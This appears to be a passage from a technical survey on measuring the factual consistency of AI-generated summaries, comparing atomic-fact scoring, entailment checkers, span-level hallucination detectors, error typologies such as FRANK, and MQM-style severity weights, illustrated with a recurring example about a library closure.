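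ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a yes-or-no verdict on the sentence would hide. In 2023, the FActScore, the percentage of atomic facts that are supported, was 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, a system with web search. Facts that annotators marked as irrelevant to the person are included in the total but not counted as supported. Without them, ChatGPT's score rises to about 65% and Perplexity's to about 85%. Perplexity's rises more because it often copied irrelevant search results. The score also ignores omissions, so a system can raise it by stating less. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per response and ChatGPT 37.

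Min and colleagues also automated the checking, and found that the total can be accurate even when judgements of single facts are not. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so it overestimated ChatGPT's own score at 65.1% instead of 58.3%. The smaller model, combined with a second test, wrongly accepted some facts and wrongly rejected others, and its estimate was 58.7%. An automatic score can therefore be accurate enough to compare systems even if the individual verdicts are too unreliable for deciding which facts to delete.

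Yang and colleagues built FIZZ, which checks a summary's atomic facts against the source document. It first replaces pronouns with names in both texts, because an entailment model may not recognise that a sentence about "he" supports a fact about "Chris Gunter". A language model then splits each summary sentence into atomic facts. An entailment model removes any fact that doesn't follow from the summary and compares each remaining fact with every sentence of the document. If no single sentence entails a fact, FIZZ adds neighbouring sentences, up to three in all, and tries again. The summary's score is the entailment probability of its least supported fact, so a score of 0.3 doesn't measure how many other facts are wrong.

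### Confidence and degree

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that the source supports a sentence. This probability measures the model's confidence that the text is consistent, not how much of the text is consistent, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean "two-thirds consistent". For example, if a summary of 20 sentences contains one obvious error, a perfect checker that reads the whole summary should be almost certain that it is inconsistent and give it a score near 0, although the source supports 95% of its sentences. A checker might reasonably be uncertain about the sentence on Jack Nicklaus's green jacket and give it 0.5, but this doesn't mean that half of the sentence is right.

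Averaging over sentences brings the score closer to the share of supported sentences, but the two can still differ. The SummaC score of 0.67 is the average of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so it means roughly that two of the three sentences have support. Three sentences that each scored 0.67 would have the same average, even though each would be rated more likely supported than not. If the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that the source really supports 67% of the sentences that score 0.67, the average would be the expected share of supported sentences in both cases. AlignScore's fall from 0.98 to 0.02 over a comma suggests that we can't assume calibration.

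Taking the minimum has a similar problem. Suppose a summary has ten facts, each with a 0.9 probability of being supported. FIZZ would give the summary a score of 0.9, but if the facts are independent, the probability that all ten are supported is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

In practice, most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, as *MiniCheck* notes, so a single sentence's score is little more than a yes or no. If the checker works, a sentence with nine correct details and one wrong one should score near 0. Measuring how much of a text is consistent therefore requires applying a threshold to each unit's score and counting the units that pass.

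### Mean or minimum when the checker makes mistakes

The minimum depends on how finely we cut the text only when the judgements are imperfect. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported units, at random. A fully consistent text then has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of passing the all-or-nothing rule if it has four units, but a 63% chance (0.95⁹) if it has nine. The mean is about 0.95 in both cases.

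Checker mistakes may be one reason why the mean does better in some tests, even against labels meant to follow the all-or-nothing rule. When Laban and colleagues replaced the mean with the minimum in SummaC's simpler version, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. The other possible reason, as Zhang and colleagues argue, is that the human labelers passed mostly correct summaries. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences and showed that all five of their models made too few errors to produce the pattern alone. They then compared human labels for single sentences with a model's verdicts on the atomic facts in those sentences. The mean again fitted the human labels better than the minimum, for every model on both datasets. A checker that agrees more closely with human labels may therefore be more lenient rather than more accurate.

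### Do smaller units help?

The evidence that splitting text into atomic facts helps is mixed. When Yang and colleagues had FIZZ compare whole sentences instead of atomic facts, its balanced accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.7%. It fell by nine points on CNN/DailyMail summaries and by 3.5 on XSum. Shorter facts also worked better. FIZZ reached 71.0% with the language model that wrote the most concise facts and 65.2% with the one that wrote the wordiest.

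*MiniCheck* reports a different result. The researchers split each sentence into atomic facts, usually two to four, and accepted the sentence only if every fact passed. Splitting made five of the eight checkers more accurate and three less accurate. AlignScore gained 1.1 points and GPT-4 gained 0.3, while the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4 and SummaC's trained version lost 3.3. Because splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, the researchers advise against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

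The two results are compatible if splitting mainly helps checkers that can't handle long or compound text. FIZZ uses an existing entailment model trained on pairs of sentences, whereas MiniCheck was trained to look for every fact in a sentence. An experiment by Laban and colleagues also suggests this explanation. With an entailment model trained on one dataset, SummaC's accuracy was 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on pairs of sentences. With a model trained on two datasets, it was 72.1% on both. Better models seem to need small units less to reach a correct verdict, although small units still show where an error is.

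Splitting can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, their entailment model correctly accepts a whole summary sentence but gives a score of only 0.33 to one of its atomic facts, "The tweet was about a rocket landing". Because FIZZ takes the minimum score, this one fact is enough to fail a consistent summary.

### Errors that disappear and facts that pad the score

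Some errors lie in the connection between two facts, so checking each fact separately can't catch them, even under the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a summary of the Harwick article reads: "Campaigners collected 2,000 signatures. As a result, the council voted to close the library." The source supports both the signatures and the vote, so the count is 2 of 2 and the minimum is 1. But the summary presents the petition as the cause of the closure, and the source doesn't connect the two events.

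To preserve the connection, *LOOMSUM* (2026) instructs the model that splits summaries to keep linked claims in one unit when a phrase such as "as a result" or "this decline" joins them, even across sentences. *DecMetrics* (2025) can detect the loss afterwards by merging the atomic facts again and having an entailment model estimate whether together they support the original text. The facts about the signatures and the vote do not support "as a result", so a low score would indicate to the user that something was lost.

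The opposite fault is to add facts that aren't worth checking. When Yang and colleagues had a model split a sentence about a mass rising from the sea, it produced "The mass is a noun". Such facts raise the mean if the checker accepts them. Adding three to the nine Harwick facts would lift the score from 0.78 to 10 of 12, or 0.83. But if the checker rejects even one, the minimum falls to 0. FIZZ filters its facts for this reason, and without the filter its accuracy on CNN/DailyMail summaries drops from 72.6% to 64.7%. A writer can also raise the mean by padding the text itself. Adding eleven true facts to the original nine about Harwick would raise the score to 18 of 20, or 0.90, without correcting either error.

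Recent models split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 responses. All but one were faithful to the response, 397 made sense on their own, and three claims were missing. The researchers did not assess whether the claims were worth counting. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses broader criteria, including whether each claim is verifiable and whether it repeats another, but still mentions trivial claims such as "2025 is a date". The lack of an agreed standard for what should count as a unit is now a bigger problem than models misreporting the text.

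### The strongest current checkers

Large language models now do much of the checking that once required special entailment models. *MaxIM* (2026), which studies summaries that grow as new text arrives, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to split the summary into atomic claims and GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.0 Flash to check them against the source in batches.

The latest detailed comparison of counting methods is by Liu and colleagues, from August 2026. They ran TriQua and two older methods, RefChecker and VeriScore, with five open-weight models on 157 biographies and compared the results with human annotators' scores. RefChecker splits text into triples of subject, relation and object, while VeriScore keeps dates, places and similar details inside each claim.

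| Method | Pearson correlation with human scores | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89 to 0.91 | 7.9 to 8.5 |
| RefChecker | 0.86 to 0.90 | 8.5 to 10.1 |
| VeriScore | 0.88 to 0.89 | 8.7 to 9.0 |

The three methods perform similarly, and all rank the biographies much as people do. An average error of eight points is small enough to distinguish a biography that is 40% right from one that is 80% right, but too large to distinguish 95% from 98%. The test also favours these methods, because the ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study contain many errors to find, and the human scores are also shares of atomic facts. The correlations show that automatic counts agree with human counts, but they don't show whether either measures what matters to a reader.

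In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) still described MiniCheck as the state of the art among small checkers. They trained a model of about a billion parameters to judge unfinished sentences, so that it can steer a summariser away from errors as it writes. They measured F1, which combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On deliberately altered news summaries, the new model scored 78.1 and MiniCheck 72.9. On summaries with errors that language models had made unprompted, the scores were 47.6 and 33.3. The comparison favours the new model because MiniCheck was trained only on complete sentences, and a lead on unfinished sentences may not carry over to complete ones.

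### Asking for a rating instead

Instead of counting, an evaluator can give an LLM judge the source and the whole summary and ask for a rating, commonly from 1 to 5. This takes one step instead of three. The judge can also consider things that a count with equal weights misses, such as a false causal link or an error that matters more than the others. But no rule connects a rating with a number of errors, so the Harwick summary might get a 3 or a 4.

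Ratings can also depend on how the scale is numbered. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had LLM judges rate the same SummEval summaries on a five-point scale numbered from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. A judge that used the scale as intended would shift every rating by the same amount and rank the summaries in the same order. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judges' consistency ratings and those of human annotators.

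| Scale | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Renumbering the scale cut the correlation for the largest of these models by more than half but changed it much less for the other two. This is probably because models produce some digits more often than others. When rating coherence from 2 to 6, the Llama models tended to answer 4 and the smaller Qwen models 2, however coherent the summary was.

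Fujinuma reduced the effect by subtracting part of a smaller related model's preferences for each digit, since the two models have the same bias. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average correlation on consistency from 0.31 to 0.37. The experiments included no larger model, and current judges may be steadier. Even so, a rating of 4 is hard to interpret unless the study reports the judge and the exact scale, since a change in either can be mistaken for a change in the summaries. *MaxIM* uses both a consistency rating from 1 to 10 and a check of atomic claims, so readers can at least compare the judge's overall rating with a count.

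## Measures that locate and name errors

An editor who knows only that the Harwick summary scores 0.78 still has to find the wrong date and the invented lawsuit. Error-level measures report each error separately, with its location, its type or both. They are also harder to apply, because two people who agree that a sentence is wrong can disagree about which words are wrong and the type of error.

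### FRANK's seven types of error

The error types in FRANK come from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event by its predicate (what happened) and its participants. Some participants are essential, such as who voted and what they voted on, while other details, such as the date, only add circumstances. Pagnoni and colleagues gave each of these parts its own error type, and added types for faulty connections between statements and for statements that a reader can't check against the source. The examples below all misreport the Harwick article.

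| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | what happened | The council rejected the closure of the Mill Lane library. |
| Entity | a main participant, or one of its attributes | The council voted to close the Mill Lane school. |
| Circumstance | the time, place, manner or a similar detail | The council voted on 5 May to close the library. |
| Coreference | a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing | The council voted to close the library. It collected 2,000 signatures against the closure. |
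| Discourse link | the order of events or the causal link between statements | Campaigners collected 2,000 signatures, so the council voted to close the library. |
| Out of article | information that the source doesn't contain | Campaigners plan to sue. |
| Grammatical | a sentence too garbled to mean anything | The library closure voted have collected. |

Minor grammatical slips don't count. Annotators could also choose "other", but did so for only about 1% of errors, so the seven types cover nearly all of these systems' errors.

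The error types are harder to apply than the table suggests. The summary sentence "Campaigners voted to close the library" has an entity error if the writer meant the council, because "campaigners" is the wrong word. If the writer meant to report what the campaigners did, "voted" is wrong and the sentence has a predicate error. The type depends on which correct sentence the annotator has in mind, and that can't be determined from the summary.

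Later schemes also classify errors differently. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses almost the same category names as FRANK, the scheme by Pagnoni and colleagues, but it treats a change from "should still reach" to "reached" as a predicate error, while FRANK lists modality (whether something happened or only might) among the circumstances. In another *InFi-Check* example, the summary swaps the numbers of students and teachers killed in a shooting. *InFi-Check* classifies this as a circumstance error, but FRANK would probably treat the numbers as attributes of the participants and the swap as an entity error. Percentages for a type of error are therefore not comparable across schemes, even where the names match.

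### What FRANK's annotators found

Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries, generated by five systems for 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and by four systems for 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers judged each sentence in the context of its summary and chose one or more error types for each sentence they rejected. By majority vote, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error. The paper reports an overall rate of 60%, although combining the two rates gives about 65%.

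All the systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but the breakdown by type still shows what a typology adds to an overall rate. Entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN/DailyMail. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries cannot contain faulty links between sentences. On CNN/DailyMail, the newer systems BERTSum and BART made errors in 23% and 27% of their summaries, compared with 62% and 74% for two older systems. The newer systems improved mainly on predicates, entities and circumstances, but still had problems with links between statements. A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to work on next, which the fall in the overall rate would not show. Grammatical errors came mostly from the older systems, and current language models probably make very few.

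Individual judgements matched the majority 91% of the time on whether a sentence was factual and 73.9% of the time on the type of error. The kappas between workers were 0.58 and 0.39, respectively. The majority verdict also agreed with one expert on 201 sentences, with a kappa of 0.86. This can be much higher than the agreement between workers because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. If each of three workers is right 90% of the time, independently, the majority is right 97% of the time.

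Pagnoni and colleagues credit the typology for the close match with the expert, since well-defined categories should make the yes-or-no decision more objective. They point to Falke and colleagues (2019), who found a kappa of only 0.65 between three crowd workers and experts, and at most 0.74 with more than nine workers. But the workers on FRANK also had a tutorial, a qualification test with a pass mark of 85%, an interface designed for the task, and bonuses that depended on how well they caught artificial errors. To separate the effect of the typology from the effects of these other differences, researchers would have to train two groups of workers in the same way and ask only one group to name the errors.

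### Five ways to record an error

An editor still can't tell from a type such as "entity error" which words to change. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compare five ways of recording errors, using the Amazon summary described earlier, which contains a wrong company, an invented record and a reversed police decision.

| Record | What it contains for this summary | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Amazon" | It can't mark the invented record or the reversed decision, because neither is a name. |
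| Span | "record number of sales", "Amazon", "ordered by the police to cease operations" | It doesn't show what is wrong inside a span. A reader might think that someone other than the police gave the order. |
| Atomic fact | "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is unsupported | It doesn't show whether the police, the company or the order is wrong. |
| Question and answer | "Amazon" is the wrong answer to "Who was investigated?" | Some answers, such as "Following Amazon's record number of sales", contain several claims at once. |
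| Free description | The source says that the police investigated Philips, not Amazon | It can express any error, but a program can't compare two descriptions character by character. |

Span annotation also can't mark omissions, because an annotator can't highlight a word that isn't there. One faulty claim in *InFi-Check* shortens "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" to "In France, he wrote his last work", which omits Italy but uses only words from the source.

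Clear rules can make spans more uniform. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) instructs annotators of patient summaries to mark the smallest continuous stretch of text that specifies the error, with only one error per span. If a summary wrongly says that a patient received Tylenol and Ciprofloxacin, the annotator marks the two drugs separately, so that the number of spans equals the number of errors. Annotators could still choose different spans under this rule. In the Harwick summary, they could mark "5 May" or only the "5", since the month is right.

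### How a small shift changes the score

To score a detector that marks spans, researchers usually compare the characters it marks, *P*, with the characters that a human annotator marked, *G*. The bars below stand for the number of characters in a set:

precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|

recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 |*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|)

intersection over union = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P* ∪ *G*|

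Suppose the annotator marks "5 May" in the first sentence of the Harwick summary, which is five characters with the space.

| The detector marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 May" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "on 5 May" | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| "5" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| the whole sentence | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| "Mill" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

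All the detectors except the last found the same error, but their F1 scores range from 0.14 to 1. The one that marks only the "5" is arguably the most precise, yet it scores 0.33. Intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1), so for any single text the two measures rank detectors in the same order, as Huang and Lane (2026) point out in *SHAM-Bench*, and so choosing one over the other doesn't solve the boundary problem.

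*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tests a detector that looks for the words a model generated with the least confidence. In one example, annotators had marked the whole statement "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", and the detector marked only "opposed Indian". Those two words would show an editor where the problem is, but their F1 against the annotated span is only 0.42. The study also uses a more lenient measure that counts any overlap between the two spans as a hit, but a detector could then mark entire texts and never miss an error.

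Counting characters also gives long errors more weight than short ones. The annotator of the Harwick summary would mark 5 characters for the date and 15 for "who plan to sue". A detector that finds only the lawsuit gets an F1 of 0.86, and one that finds only the date gets 0.40. The scores differ only because the lawsuit error is longer, which doesn't make it more serious. A wrong digit in a drug dose would count for even less than the date because it is a single character.

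Published F1 scores also depend on how researchers combine results across texts. Suppose nine out of ten texts contain no errors and a detector marks nothing in all ten. If each text is scored separately, with 1 for rightly marking nothing, the average is 0.9. If the characters from all ten texts are pooled and scored together, the score is 0. This difference probably explains why the detector LettuceDetect-Large scores 0.83 on one set of answers in Huang and Lane's evaluation and 0.64 on nearly the same answers in Dong, Bai and colleagues' *SOPO* (2026). Huang and Lane average over texts and evidently give credit for rightly marking nothing, while the scores in *SOPO* look pooled.

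### Span detectors in 2026

Those answers come from RAGTruth, a popular collection of texts with human-marked spans. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes its contents as the output of six language models answering questions from a passage, summarising news, and turning structured data into text. It has 15,090 texts for training and 2,700 for testing, and its official measure is character-level F1.

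Dong and colleagues trained a detector with 4 billion parameters on RAGTruth, using the F1 of its spans as the reward. This reward is erratic for short errors, where a shift of one token can lower it from 1.0 to 0.2, and the detector may get no reward on hard texts. They therefore added a larger model as a teacher. When the detector's spans score below 0.6, the teacher's feedback often identifies the faulty step in the detector's reasoning and includes a leading question, without giving the answer, and the detector tries again. Each extra attempt reduces the reward. In testing, the detector has one attempt and no teacher.

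| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 for spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

SOPO's F1 was 84.8 for detecting whether a text contains any error, more than 20 points higher than for locating error spans. On news summaries alone, its span F1 was 55.7 and its recall was 46.2, so it missed over half of the characters marked as errors.

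GPT-5 flagged more of the text that annotators had marked than SOPO did, but over two-thirds of the text it flagged was unmarked. Some of those extra flags are probably correct. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotations miss many errors and uses RAGTruth++, a more complete annotation of 408 of the test texts. A model trained on RAGTruth can learn which errors its annotators tended to overlook and where they put the boundaries of an error, but a prompted model can't learn these habits and loses points when it departs from them.

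Results on other collections fit this explanation. Huang and Lane combined 6,461 texts from six annotated datasets and ran seven detectors on them. One, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth, had an average F1 of 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries, but 0.32 and 0.36 on summaries from two other datasets. GPT-5-mini, given only a prompt, scored 0.54, 0.39 and 0.51 on the same three sets. The prompted model therefore looks like the safer choice for checking texts unlike those in RAGTruth.

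Huang and Lane also examined why GPT-5-mini scored low. Its spans overlapped with 7,542 (75%) of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, so it usually found the error but marked different boundaries. They then had GPT-5.4 examine the 2,524 missed spans, and it attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes, which would leave only about 9% of all marked spans as real misses. No person checked that classification, and one language model may overlook the same errors as another, so 9% is probably too low. Still, a detector with an average F1 around 0.5 can be much more useful to an editor than that score suggests.

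Conversely, a detector can score reasonably well on the yes-or-no question but locate hardly any errors. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tests detectors on answers written by coding agents, which are AI systems that read and change software.

| Detector | F1 for yes or no | F1 for spans |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, trained for this task | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted for this task | 0.70 | 0.22 |
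| LettuceDetect-Large, trained on RAGTruth | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.67 | none |

MiniCheck caught every faulty answer, but its precision was only 0.50. When half the answers are faulty, a detector that rejects everything gets the same precision and the same F1 of 0.67. The older LettuceDetect has an F1 barely above that. This weakness is obvious from the span scores but hard to see from the yes-or-no scores.

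### Describing errors in words

Describing errors in free text avoids the boundary problem. To test how well language models write such descriptions, Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL from 1,650 summaries in DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each summary. Only a quarter of the explanations were usable unchanged. Many combined several errors, and others were vague, mistaken or incomplete. The researchers rewrote them so that each description covered one error, and then checked further errors that a language model suggested. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131, including those in the 128 supposedly consistent summaries mentioned earlier.

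The benchmark has 1,405 summaries, of which 1,121 contain errors. Two people annotated the same 150 examples, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.73. The researchers removed 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, so the benchmark is somewhat less ambiguous than the texts a checker would be used on in practice.

A model reads the source and the summary and lists the errors. GPT-4o then matches this list against the human one. Precision is the share of the model's errors that are on the human list, and recall is the share of the human list that the model found. If a model flags the wrong date in the Harwick summary, misses the error about the lawsuit and lists something that isn't an error, its precision and recall are both 0.5. GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 against matches made by people, so using it as the judge adds little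 noise.

Of four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.67, and the other three scored between 0.56 and 0.59. Several generations of models have followed, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison between methods may be less dated. Asking a model to reason and then list the errors gave an average F1 of 0.60, while splitting the summary into atomic facts and checking each one gave 0.55.

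Asking a yes-or-no question first made the results worse. When the models had to decide whether a summary was consistent, and listed errors only if they said no, average recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42. Precision rose from 0.64 to 0.76, but F1 dropped to 0.54. Even a perfect yes-or-no step would have raised F1 only to 0.63. The models tended not to reject whole summaries, so they missed faulty ones. Having the models list errors, and counting a summary as inconsistent if they listed any, also gave a higher F1 on the yes-or-no question than asking it directly. Looking for particular errors probably forces a more thorough reading.

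The models had two characteristic weaknesses. The first was treating omissions as errors, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contains. This was one of the two most common kinds of false alarm. The Harwick summary, for example, leaves out that the signatures were against the closure, but that doesn't make it inconsistent. The second weakness was failing to recognize claims that the source implies but doesn't state.

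The models' second weakness was accepting true details that the source doesn't contain. In one example, the source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, but the source doesn't name it. Each model missed more errors of this kind than of any other. The researchers took such errors that GPT-4o had missed and replaced the true detail with a similar false one, such as a different British city for "London". GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of them. It might have caught a few of the originals on a second attempt, but hardly that many, so it had evidently been comparing the summary with its own knowledge as well as with the source.

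This leniency does little harm to a reader who only wants to avoid falsehoods. But when someone uses such a checker to measure consistency, a system that adds many true statements of its own will score higher than it should.

### Predicting the type of an error

Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, built a model called FineGrainFact that predicts which types of error a summary contains. It uses four types, which combine intrinsic or extrinsic with noun phrase or predicate, and works as follows:

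1. Extract from the source and the summary every statement of who did what to whom.
2. Turn each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each statement in the summary, give the most weight to the related statements in the source.
4. From the combined result, estimate the probability of each type of error.

The model can also show the source statements with the most weight, so a person can check the prediction without reading the whole article. It doesn't show which words of the summary are wrong.

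An example from the paper shows how fine the distinctions are. In the article being summarized, a boy is on a video call to his father when he notices that the house is on fire. If a summary says he was calling his mother, "Marcy Smith", the error is intrinsic because her name appears in the article, but if it says he was calling "Maggie Smith", the error is extrinsic because that name does not appear. Both summaries contradict the article in the same way, so both errors would be intrinsic under the definitions of Ji and colleagues.

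Chan and colleagues trained and tested the model on 4,489 summaries from four annotated collections, including FRANK and one by Goyal and Durrett (2021). Its average F1 over the four error types was 46.4, compared with 45.1 for BERT, a general language model trained on the same data, so extracting statements helped only slightly. The model scored 48.6 on summaries from the oldest systems and 35.1 on those from the newest (2020 or later). As summarisers improved, their remaining errors became subtler and harder to classify.

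Large language models need no special training for the task. In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) give a model the source and the summary and have it assign each summary sentence, with a short reason, to one of nine categories: FRANK's seven types, "other error" or "no error". The share of sentences with "no error" is a graded score, so one request produces both a score and a list of error types. They tested the method on FRANK.

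| Model | Detects whether a sentence has an error (balanced accuracy) | Names the type correctly (average over seven types) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.0% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.4% | 42.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14.3% |

GPT-4o did best on out-of-article errors (70.6%) and entity errors (69.2%). On each of the other types, it was right half the time or less. The two columns aren't directly comparable, since guessing correctly among seven types is harder than guessing correctly between two answers. These models are well behind current ones.

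Even a better model would face some of this difficulty, because the human labels are uncertain. An individual worker on FRANK matched the majority on the error type only 73.9% of the time, even though the worker's own vote was counted in determining that majority. A model can hardly be expected to do much better than the people whose labels it has to reproduce. Naming an error is also harder than detecting one, because a checker must work out what the sentence should have said as well as see that the source doesn't support it. There may be more than one answer, as with "Campaigners voted to close the library". Song and colleagues also allow only one type per sentence, although some sentences contain several errors.

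Naming errors is much easier when each has an intended type. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors of eleven types into correct texts, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to name the type, mark the span and write a correction in one pass. The types include both factual errors about the world and inconsistencies with a source. On 2,248 test texts, half of them without errors, the model was right about whether there was an error in 89.10% of cases and right about the type in 83.05%. The difference of about six points comes from texts in which the model found an error but named the wrong type. These make up about 12% of the faulty texts, and the model correctly named at least 84% of the errors it found.

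That is far above the results on FRANK, but the test was easier. Annotators kept an inserted error only if it clearly fitted the definition of its type. A third of the original examples failed this check, and annotators edited many of them to fit. Errors that a summariser makes by accident aren't written to fit a definition.

### Whether detail costs accuracy

The evidence is mixed on whether having to report details makes a checker worse at yes-or-no decisions. Xu and colleagues trained a second version of their model on the same texts with only yes-or-no labels, and it beat the detailed version on several tests from other sources. But the detector that Dong and colleagues trained only to mark spans matched the best specialised yes-or-no detector on RAGTruth, with an F1 of 84.8 against 83.9. The models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested made better yes-or-no decisions when they had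 to list the errors.

Marking a span or describing an error requires a checker to compare particular words with the source, which it needs to do for a yes-or-no verdict anyway. Choosing among eleven named types is an extra task, and it may take up some of what a small model can learn. A checker can probably locate errors with little or no loss of accuracy, but naming their types is less reliable and more likely to reduce accuracy.

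## Serious, harmless and disputed errors

An error count gives every error the same weight, regardless of how serious it is or whether people agree that it is an error. In the Harwick summary, "5 May" clearly contradicts "3 May", but people can disagree about how much two days matter. In the sentence about Jack Nicklaus's six Masters titles, the number matters to a golf fan, but people disagree about whether a source that mentions only green jackets supports it. Severity weights can account for how much an error matters, and extra labels or a record of how many annotators objected can account for disagreement about whether it is an error.

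### Severity weights in machine translation

Machine translation has a detailed system for weighting errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which two European Union projects developed between 2012 and 2018. An annotator marks each error in a translation, names its type and grades its severity, and a table of weights turns the list into a score. Users choose error types and weights to suit their purpose. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these weights for news translation:

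| Severity | Type of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | a passage too garbled for anyone to list its errors | 25 |
| Major | any other | 5 |
| Minor | punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | any other | 1 |
| Neutral | a matter of taste | 0 |

The instructions to annotators in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describe a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or reduces its usability. A minor error means the style, grammar or word choice could be better. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its meaning depends on context and annotators would probably disagree about it.

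A passage's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over the annotators, so lower is better. Suppose three annotators read a translation of the Harwick article. The first marks a wrong date as major (5), an awkward phrase as minor (1) and a misplaced comma (0.1), for a total of 6.1. The second marks only the date and the phrase, with the same weights, for a total of 6. The third marks only the date, as minor, for a total of 1. The passage scores (6.1 + 6 + 1) / 3, or 4.37.

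This average combines how serious an error is with how many annotators marked it. A major error that only one of the three annotators marks adds 5/3, or 1.67, to the score, while a minor error that all three mark adds 1. Someone who has only the final score can't tell whether it comes from a major error that the annotators disagreed about or a few minor ones that they all marked, so the individual annotations are worth keeping.

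Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and used resampling to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was under each. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems, so it doesn't mean that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) applies a similar test to four sets of weights for minor, major and critical errors. The set 1, 5 and 10 was the most stable, but its rank correlation was 0.27, against about 0.05 for the other three, which is weak support for any of them.

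The choice of weights can change the order of two systems only if one makes more major errors and the other more minor ones. In the English–German results, the three human translations had the fewest errors of both kinds, so they would rank above all seven machine systems under any positive weights. The machine systems eTranslation and Tencent scored 2.33 and 2.35. Tencent had slightly fewer major errors and slightly more minor ones, so it would overtake eTranslation if a major error had a weight above about 10. But their scores are so close that their order may be due to chance.

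### Weights for summaries, simplified texts and papers

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, adapted MQM to summaries and called the result PolyTope. An annotator selects a faulty stretch of text, names the type of error and says which part of the sentence it affects. A fixed table then assigns the severity, and the score follows from the number of errors at each level:

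score = 100 × (1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / number of words)

In the Harwick summary, the wrong date contradicts the source on a time, which the table lists as a critical error. The invented lawsuit is an unsupported predicate, which is also critical if the claim is false. PolyTope doesn't count outside material as inaccurate if it is factually correct. If both errors count, the 30-word summary scores 100 × (1 − 20/30), or 33. The scores in the paper imply deductions about half as large, with the same ratio between severity levels, which would make the score 67.

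Annotators using the table don't have to judge severity, and their scores on 20 documents agreed closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86. But the table doesn't account for the content. PolyTope defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use, and a date that is wrong by two days hardly makes a text unfit for a reader who only wants to know whether the library is closing.

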